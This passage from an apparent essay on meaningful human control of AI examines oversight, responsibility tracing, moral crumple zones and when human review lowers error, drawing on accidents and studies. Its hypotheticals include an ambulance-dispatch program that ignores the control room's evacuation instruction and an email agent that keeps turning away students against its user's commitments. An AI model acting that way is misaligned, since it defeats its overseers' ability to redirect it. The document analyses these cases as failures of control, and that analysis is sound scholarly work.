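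A defender could reject agent-neutral reasons, but this would rule out many moral theories. Returning to motivating reasons would also work, since these belong to particular people, but it would lose the connection to guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise and let tracing alone determine who is responsible. A Persian article, *هوش مصنوعی و کنترل معنادار بشری*, similarly holds that a responsibility gap closes when a person takes responsibility for a mechanism that responds to agent-neutral reasons.

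Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility. They imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The agent has tracked her proximal reasons but missed her commitment to mentoring. That commitment binds her because she supervises these students, so it is her reason even if its ultimate basis is agent-neutral.

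Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only where someone occupies a suitable role. They also propose that, before the agent starts, she write a *normative agenda* stating the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. She would then inspect the agent's record and revise the agenda. A pattern like the one affecting her students might take several rounds to correct, because she may not think of it until she sees it.

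*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) illustrates a more direct objection to tracking only normative reasons with a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A moral operational design domain, which states the situations in which a system can and ought to work, could exclude judgements about destinations. Veluwenkamp could also answer that people's authority to decide where they go is itself a normative reason. Designers would still have to weigh that reason against the child's interests.

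### Good goals and bad orders

Suppose a program dispatches ambulances to keep average waiting times low, and does it well. One night a hospital floods, and the control room instructs the program to keep four ambulances free for an evacuation, but it carries on as before. Its goal is good, but it fails the tracking condition because its behaviour did not change when the dispatchers' reasons did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow that an efficient system with a worthy goal can fail in this way.

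*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without using the theory of responsibility. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It counts the inability to reset goals as one way of losing control, and the dispatchers can no longer reset theirs.

John's car also ignored an instruction, but it did so in response to a reason against that instruction. Under the two sample rules, it would have let him accelerate past an empty parked car. The ambulance program would have carried on no matter what reason the dispatchers had. An inspector who sees a system ignore an instruction therefore needs to find out what would have made it comply.

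In the opposite case, the system obeys an operator whose reasons are bad. Kozlovski mentions a passenger who, in revenge, wants his car to drive over a neighbour's flower bed. If the car obeys, and would have turned round had he changed his mind, it tracks his motivating reasons perfectly. It fails on Veluwenkamp's reading because the neighbour's claim to her garden does not affect what it does. The car would still meet a specification that only requires it to track "the operator's reasons". To rule this out, the specification has to name the other people whose reasons count, or add a separate ban like the one on selecting applicants by age.

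### Reasons that do not settle the matter

All this assumes that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one course of action. Kozlovski argues that often they don't. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between being a lawyer and being a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they aren't exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

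Kozlovski's military example is a commander whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages. The commander has to balance justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could give each reason a score and calculate the best response, but its designers would have to invent the unit of measurement. Kozlovski thinks the proximity scale has the same problem if its values are scores of this kind. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make a weaker claim, because for them only the relative order of reasons matters. But their two sample rules turn this order into a ranking of priority, so the objection applies to the rules.

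Despite the objection, a system can still track reasons in a more modest way, by avoiding responses that the reasons clearly exclude and changing course when a new reason is strong enough to settle the matter. For the remaining choices, Kozlovski suggests, as one option, that the system flag the case for a person to decide. But if such cases are as common as he believes, a system that flagged them all might not be much help.

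People may also discover their reasons only while using a system. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that this is normal in creative work with generative AI, where an unexpected image can change what an artist is trying to do. Cao therefore proposes *dynamic-reflexive tracking*, which requires that the artist's reasons can form and change during the work, that she can reflect on them, and that they alter what comes next. She must also be able to reject the system's default direction and start one it did not offer.

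Cao is concerned with authorship, and these conditions would be excessive for a car's brakes. But Cao also warns that a system may predict from someone's past choices that she likes blue without responding to her reasons for using blue in this work, and that warning applies more widely. In hiring, a program might learn that a recruiter favours graduates of one university and keep ranking them highly after she has decided that this was a mistake.

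## Tracing: a person understands, can act and answers for the result

The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands it. This excludes systems that respond to all the right reasons but that nobody is in a position to answer for. Suppose a hiring program ranks applicants on exactly the qualities that should count. The managers who commissioned it have left the firm, and the recruiters who use it now treat its rankings as facts about the applicants. The program then rejects someone unfairly. Nobody on the current staff knew enough about it to foresee this, and none of them thinks of the rejection as their own doing.

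### From the drunk driver to the pilot

Tracing comes from the ownership half of guidance control, which is needed because responding to reasons isn't enough. A brainwashed man may respond sensibly to reasons, but they are the reasons of whoever brainwashed him. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. They have to see, based on their evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects.

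Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine ownership with an existing philosophical idea called tracing. A drunk driver who causes a serious accident may be too incapacitated at that moment to control what he does. He is still responsible because he chose to drink earlier, knowing that he would drive and could cause an accident. Responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

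The drunk driver's case involves one person at two moments. An autonomous system adds more people and puts a machine between them and the result, as in an example from van den Hoven's earlier work. Modern airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can swerve the aircraft to safety and coordinate with another aircraft nearby. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, but they may override it, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs. Suppose a pilot ought to override the system but finds that the cockpit gives her no way to do so. She can't prevent the collision at that point, but before the flight she had a duty to check whether she could do her job with the equipment, or to have someone check for her. If she could have done this and didn't, her responsibility traces back to the missed check.

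A pilot who did check still had to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, because no pilot can inspect every component. If one of them failed, responsibility for the accident may trace back to that person instead of her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude from this that designers have a duty not to make it impossible or unduly difficult for operators to find out whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

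Tracing can't extend to every cause, though. An engineer who chose a sensor ten years ago may have contributed to a collision, but she is responsible for it only if she could have known what her choice might lead to. The drunk driver meets this condition because he knew what drinking before a drive could do.

### Two kinds of understanding in one person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who:

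1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects because of their role.

The words "in a position to" mean that people cannot escape responsibility by not reading the manual. But a careless firm can use the same wording as an excuse, by handing its operators a 400-page manual and claiming that they were in a position to understand. Whether they were depends on how much time and training they had.

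Tracing requires one person to understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its use. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders know that these decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both kinds of understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Training the commanders would close the gap, as would making the programmers answerable for releasing the weapon.

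Training may have to prepare commanders for a great deal. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, listed what a general would need to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The general must compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, allow for civilians nearby, and judge whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place. The general must also consider how closely people need to supervise the weapon, how well trained they are, whether they could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy might take over its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because official procedures require it, which is one of their reasons for thinking that NATO's existing targeting procedures won't guarantee control over future weapons.

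A single well-informed engineer with no say in how a system is used would not be enough, despite the wording "at least one person", because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. In his interview with TU Delft, Abbink says that "at least one" often means organisations and groups in practice, because many people handle the software and it changes quickly. He wants everyone involved in design or implementation to be aware of their responsibility. Where they aren't, he thinks developers must admit that the system is no longer under meaningful control and not present it to the user as if it were.

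### Forward and backward links

An inspector can't see whether a person understands something, so engineers need signs of tracing that they can check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control*, propose two links between what people decide and what a system does:

- **Forward link:** anyone who makes a decision with moral implications about the system's design, deployment or use is aware of their responsibility for it, even if the system carries the decision out.
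- **Backward link:** for any consequence of the system's actions, it is easy to identify the human decisions and actions that led to it.

One of their two main examples is a program that scores video interviews by applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with the firm's current employees and on their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the program lists the applicants who go through to the next round. The forward link holds if the manager who sets the pass mark realises that she is rejecting people, though she will never write to any of them. The backward link holds if someone can trace a single applicant's rejection to the people who set the pass mark, chose the training data and decided to buy the program.

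Either link can exist without the other. A firm might log every change to the pass mark, with a name and a date, while the staff who change it regard it as a technical setting. Another firm's staff might take their responsibility seriously but keep no records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that tracing fails in the second firm too, and acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original condition. People are no less responsible when there is no record, though they are harder to find. The stricter version is still justified for engineering, because someone must be able to check whether a requirement is met.

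They suggest that teams log all relevant decisions about design, use and policy. They also recommend a *values hierarchy*, which connects a broad value to specific norms, and those norms to concrete requirements. For the interview program, "fair treatment" might lead to the norm "an accent must not count against anyone", and that norm to the requirement "the score must not use tone of voice". If someone later puts tone of voice back in, they can see which value the change affects.

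The problem of many hands makes both links harder to maintain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a problem of many things, since sensors, processors and other devices also influence one another. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a crash in Arizona in March 2018 that involved both problems. An Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features could probably have stopped it in time, but they were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down.

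The backward link from this death leads to several decisions. Some people built the software that misclassified the woman, others disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, and others designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself. The forward link can fail because each person relies on someone else. An engineer may think it safe to disable the automatic braking because there is a driver, while the driver may look away because the car seems to be driving safely.

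Several people can share responsibility for one result, unless each has a legitimate excuse, so a team has to look at everyone who can influence the system. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises one framework for autonomous weapons because it includes only the operator. Designers, regulators and society can also exert control from a distance. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that scores how much meaningful human control each person can exert.

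### Ability, authority and responsibility

Awareness of responsibility is little use to someone who can't do anything about the result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore adopt a rule from the human-factors researcher Frank Flemisch and his colleagues, which puts three quantities in order:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

*Ability* is what a person needs to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out, including skill and resources such as time, information and tools. *Control authority* is what the person is permitted and enabled to decide or override. For each task, people should have authority only if they are able to perform it, and responsibility only if they have authority over it. Machines can also have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reserve responsibility for humans, so whatever a machine is able and allowed to do must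 trace back to people.

At one point they write that authority should not be smaller than ability, which reverses the first relation. Their definition and examples show they mean that ability should not be smaller than authority. The reversed rule would give people authority over everything they were able to do, so a junior recruiter who knew how to change the pass mark would be entitled to change it.

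Both of their main examples violate the rule:

| | Driver told to supervise an automated car | Manager who signs off a program's rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | To steer, brake and take over at any time | To set the pass mark and decide whom to hire |
| Responsibility | For whatever the car does | For every rejection |
| Ability | Too little if the alert comes at the last second, or if attention or driving skill has faded | Too little if there is no explanation of the scores, or if the manager hardly takes part in the assessment |

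The driver mostly lacks time, while the manager mostly lacks information. Because the program compiles the list of successful applicants, the manager may also never look at the people below the pass mark. She has the authority to accept a good applicant whom the program rejected, but no occasion to use it. A stop button would not help her much, and a better explanation on the dashboard would not have given Banner more time to brake.

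There are three ways to restore the order. Designers can increase ability, for instance with earlier alerts or with scores that refer to what the job requires. They can reduce the person's authority by letting the car brake for itself when no human could react in time. Or the firm or the law can move responsibility to those who had more control, such as the car's manufacturer. The second remedy conflicts with the popular principle that a human must always have final authority over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that this principle is right only in some contexts, because human capabilities are limited. If the car takes over braking, someone still has to answer for how it brakes, so the second remedy usually requires the third. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later placed ability, authority and responsibility in a larger model that also covers autonomy and accountability (*Holistic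 Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*).

### How much ability supervisors have

Whether a particular job satisfies the rule has to be checked empirically, and research going back decades suggests that supervisors are often less able than their job descriptions assume. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", including that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and that the operator's skills deteriorate. The person who has to take over in an emergency may therefore be out of practice at the task it requires.

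A crash in 2009 seems to fit this description. Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could no longer work, so two fairly junior pilots had to take control. They had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. The aircraft stalled. The standard remedy is to lower the nose, but one of the pilots kept pulling it up. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so each correct movement to lower the nose set the warning off again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died. Elish recounts that commentators have suggested loss of skill as a main reason the pilots did not recover from the stall. In a single accident, the effect of lost skill can't be separated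 from the effects of the confusing alarms or of controls that didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

Automation bias can affect even supervisors who have kept their skills. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an *omission error*), or follow its advice despite contradictory evidence (a *commission error*). *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research showing that experts are susceptible too, and that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system. In one study Green cites, London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

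Vigilance also lapses when a system works reliably. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. The paper gives the hypothetical example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind can't help wandering.

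A driver whose mind has wandered needs time to recover. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels from about 55 to more than 700 metres in the takeover times already mentioned.

Much of this research concerns risk scores, facial recognition and aircraft from before 2022, so its error rates may not carry over to current AI. But staying alert could well become harder as systems improve. Suppose a recruiter checks 100 rankings a day. If one in 20 is badly wrong, she comes across five mistakes a day and stays in practice. If only one in 2,000 is, she comes across one mistake about every 20 working days and has to spot it after nearly 2,000 rankings that were fine.

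Some evidence is encouraging. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its mistaken scores. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which operators became better at catching errors after training that exposed them to some. Supervisors' ability seems to vary with the job and their preparation, so a development team has to measure it in the people who will do the work.

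People's sense of responsibility also depends on the design. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt that they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. They may have judged their position correctly. Telling operators that they are responsible may therefore not create a forward link, because people who can't change the outcome have good reason not to believe it.

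### The moral crumple zone

If responsibility stays with an operator who lacks ability, the operator may take the blame for other people's decisions. Elish calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense. This is in a sense the opposite of a responsibility gap. People do blame somebody, but unfairly, often because they find a gap uncomfortable.

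Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open, and other valves were still closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. The operators had the authority to override the safety system but lacked the information to use that authority well.

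Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. "Human" meant the operators, although people had also designed the control room, and managers had put up with trouble from the clogged pipe for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the mistakes closest to the accident drew attention away from all the others.

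Soon after the crash in Arizona, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Abbink reports a similar pattern in simulation studies at Delft, where people held drivers responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. The tendency to blame the driver therefore doesn't depend entirely on hasty news reports.

Rules can encourage it too. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If poor interaction between pilot and autopilot causes a crash, as on Flight 447, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

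Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. News reports blamed the computer, and victims sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation had established the cause. Her few famous accidents can't show how common moral crumple zones are. But the contrast suggests that a good backward link protects operators, because investigators can find the other decisions involved before the public settles on human error as the explanation.

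### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Lawmakers can create a moral crumple zone by requiring human oversight that nobody can perform. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, which an agency can get round by having an official rubber-stamp the output. Some require that officials keep their discretion. Others require "meaningful" oversight, under which officials must be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that research supports none of the three. Officials often override algorithms when they shouldn't, and explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

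Green thinks such policies also do harm, because they give the public a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and shift blame from the leaders who adopt the algorithms to the staff who operate them. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief said the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the vendors, who chose to use the system, more responsible than the investigators.

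Courts have also relied on oversight for reassurance. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use the program if it may not change any sentence, and if it does change some, the court still has to decide whether it is good enough to do so.

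Sterz and colleagues respond to critics like Green by asking when oversight would work. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can really change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a pseudo-option.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, the risks and what their interventions would do.
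- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and follow it through, which an exhausted person may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

On their definition, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. They can therefore equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions program and deliberately overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour would be fully responsible but completely ineffective as an overseer.

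The formula needs tracing to account for earlier choices. An overseer who arrives at work drunk is responsible for what he misses that day because he met all three conditions when he started drinking. Without tracing, he would not count as responsible, since he lacks self-control by the time he arrives. The same goes for a manager who lacks epistemic access because she skipped the training.

Checking the four conditions also reveals problems that aren't obvious from a person's job title. A recruiter who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness may have conflicting intentions if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview people who look less suitable. Requiring overseers to write a report whenever they override the program could make them more careful, or could discourage them from overriding it when they should. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of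 AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, applies the conditions to job design. It suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, though such work can't rule out ill will.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list, but consider it a loose collection that mixes a very concrete stop button with a vague duty to understand. The list also omits the system's inputs. A recruiter who fully understands a score may still not notice that the program received the wrong applicant's interview.

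Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less than it may seem. His evidence shows that many overseers lack epistemic access or self-control, so Sterz and colleagues would call their oversight ineffective. But their four conditions don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that varies with the context. An agency could therefore claim to meet the conditions when its oversight doesn't work, and create the false assurance that Green describes. Green would require the agency to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it adopts the algorithm.

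Green also objects that even a perfect overseer would make it easier for an agency to defend a system it should not use at all, such as one that expands unjust surveillance. Tracing helps with this because it can lead to someone other than the operator. In Detroit, the police chief adopted a system that was nearly always wrong. A forward link would have required him to recognise, when he adopted it, that he would have to answer for the arrests that followed.

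## Usefulness: what human control adds to performance and what it costs

Detroit's police got neither usefulness nor control from a facial recognition system that was nearly always wrong, but a system can have one without the other. The hiring program was still useful after its managers had left the firm, because it ranked applicants on the right qualities, but nobody controlled it. If a smaller firm bought a similar program and put a trained recruiter in charge of it, the program would be under control. But the firm wouldn't need it if it got only four applications per job and the recruiter read them all anyway.

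Human control sometimes makes a system useless. Matthias's cancer program, for example, would have no purpose if a pathologist had to check every image. Usually the effect is less drastic, and human review may even make a system more useful by catching its mistakes.

### When review lowers error

Suppose a system gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases, and a person reviews every answer. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong answers, but also overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after review is

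e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers errors the reviewer missed, and the second covers errors the reviewer introduced. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f

For example, a reviewer might correct 60% of wrong answers and overturn 5% of right ones. These numbers and the 2,000 cases in the table are invented.

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 5% of cases |
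|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer corrects | 120 | 60 |
| Right answers the reviewer overturns | 90 | 95 |
| Wrong answers after review | 170 (8.5%) | 135 (6.75%) |

The same reviewer improves the first system's results and worsens the second's, because the second system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overturn. The break-even point is an error rate of f/(d + f), or about 7.7% here. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who still corrected 60% of its errors would do more harm than good by overturning more than about six in every 1,000 right answers.

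Both *d* and *f* must be measured, because one can't be inferred from the other. For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends examining people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. Automation bias tends to lower both *d* and *f*. A reviewer who approves everything neither improves nor worsens the results.

The better a system gets, the more the case for human review depends on reasons other than accuracy.

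One of these is that the formula counts all errors alike, though some are much worse than others. In the right-hand column of the table, review removes 60 errors and adds 95, but it is still worthwhile if the errors it removes do more than about 1.6 times as much harm, on average, as those it adds. This could easily be true in cancer screening, since a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. But the reviewer has to be good at catching the severe errors in particular, and gets little practice if these are rare.

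A firm may also keep a reviewer so that somebody can answer for each decision. In the example, this would add 35 wrong decisions in every 2,000 cases, and the firm should at least know that number.

Finally, people may disagree about which answers are right because they weigh values differently. They then have no agreed error rate to put into the formula, and somebody has to make the choice and defend it.

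### How people and AI perform together

The best-known evidence on joint performance is now mostly of historical interest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

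The second result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed, so these results are highly relevant to human review.

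Most of that AI was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract the results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

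Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that having a person check a complete answer may be a poor use of that person. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that telling people how their decisions turned out, as well as explaining the AI's advice, may also improve results.

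*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that fit the break-even formula. It analyses ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases the AI correctly contradicted the person, who adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% the AI wrongly contradicted the person, who rightly kept their own answer 80% of the time.

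If people never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, they corrected about 45% of the AI's errors and overturned about 18% of its right answers. The error rate would then rise from 23% with the AI alone to about 26% with a person deciding. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people advised by the AI did better than the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure. A person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. By the same rough arithmetic, though, it is only about as accurate as the AI alone, and it requires a second person in a fifth to a half of cases.

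In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and to 10% of the correct ratings. Even if every justified objection had led to the right rating, this checking would have made the ratings more accurate overall only if the AI was wrong more than about 18% of the time.

A reviewer could instead look only at cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, if those could be identified. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with more than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. They used the model's stated confidence to decide which questions went to people. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model was often just as confident in its wrong answers as in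 its right ones. They had to leave one set of factual questions out of this test because the model already answered 98.3% of them correctly. On questions like these, a reviewer who corrected 60% of the errors would still lower overall accuracy if they also changed more than about one in 100 right answers to wrong ones.

Some teams do beat their best member. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz-style questions with AI partners. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and the teams got 81.7%. Picking the best AI on the team for each question with hindsight would have given only about three quarters. The people helped mainly by choosing well between the AIs' answers, since only 7.7% of final answers differed from what both AIs had said.

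Results in medicine are less clear. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of 70 clinicians solving diagnostic problems. Those who worked with an AI scored 85% when it gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, while those with traditional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to show whether the AI does better alone than with a clinician.

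### Mistaken corrections

Experts can also be wrong when they are sure they have caught an error. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, along with answers from the experts who contributed them. A world expert could typically solve each problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers to those problems were right, and it had solved 49 of the 50 overall.

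If a research group had used Astra for these calculations and let the experts' solutions overrule it, the group would have replaced several right answers with wrong ones and corrected at most one error. The researchers avoided this by checking both answers when Astra and the experts disagreed. A review procedure can require the same, though each disagreement then costs more to resolve. Astra's answers cost less than three dollars each on average, far less than a day of a physicist's time.

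Chandra and colleagues say that people still have to set the direction, because current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a better one when they get stuck. They base this on experience and conversations, not on the test, but it suggests that people can lose their advantage in checking calculations well before they lose it in deciding what to calculate.

Mistaken corrections do more harm in court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in an American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, but the judges could overrule it. They overruled it for 12% of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants it would have detained, according to the NBER summary *Algorithms, Judicial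 Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A judge may release more people than the algorithm recommends because the judge values liberty more, which is not an error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Misconduct by released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

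The other 10% did better. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, such as whether a defendant had a drug problem or could afford bail. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they released fewer of the next defendants. A court concerned only with accuracy could let the better judges overrule the algorithm and restrict the rest, but it would have to explain to defendants why their judge had less discretion than a colleague.

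### Delay and lost throughput

Review also takes time. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments against debtors who never responded to a creditor's lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers' law students took about 14 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000.

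The haste leads to errors. Of 188 judgments the researchers audited, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% awarded too much. AI may help by making the reviewer faster. In an experiment with 66 law students, an assistant that quoted the relevant passages from the case files made them 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The experiment compared them with unaided students, so it doesn't show how much the students added to what the assistant could do alone.

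Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy could end up paying for about a third more review.

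Delays get much worse when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose a control room can answer 10 requests a minute but receives 12. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait 12 minutes.

Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests piled up and the delayed responses added to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check out of caution, but the waiting cars blocked streets that emergency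 vehicles needed. The company responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

### Certifying the system instead

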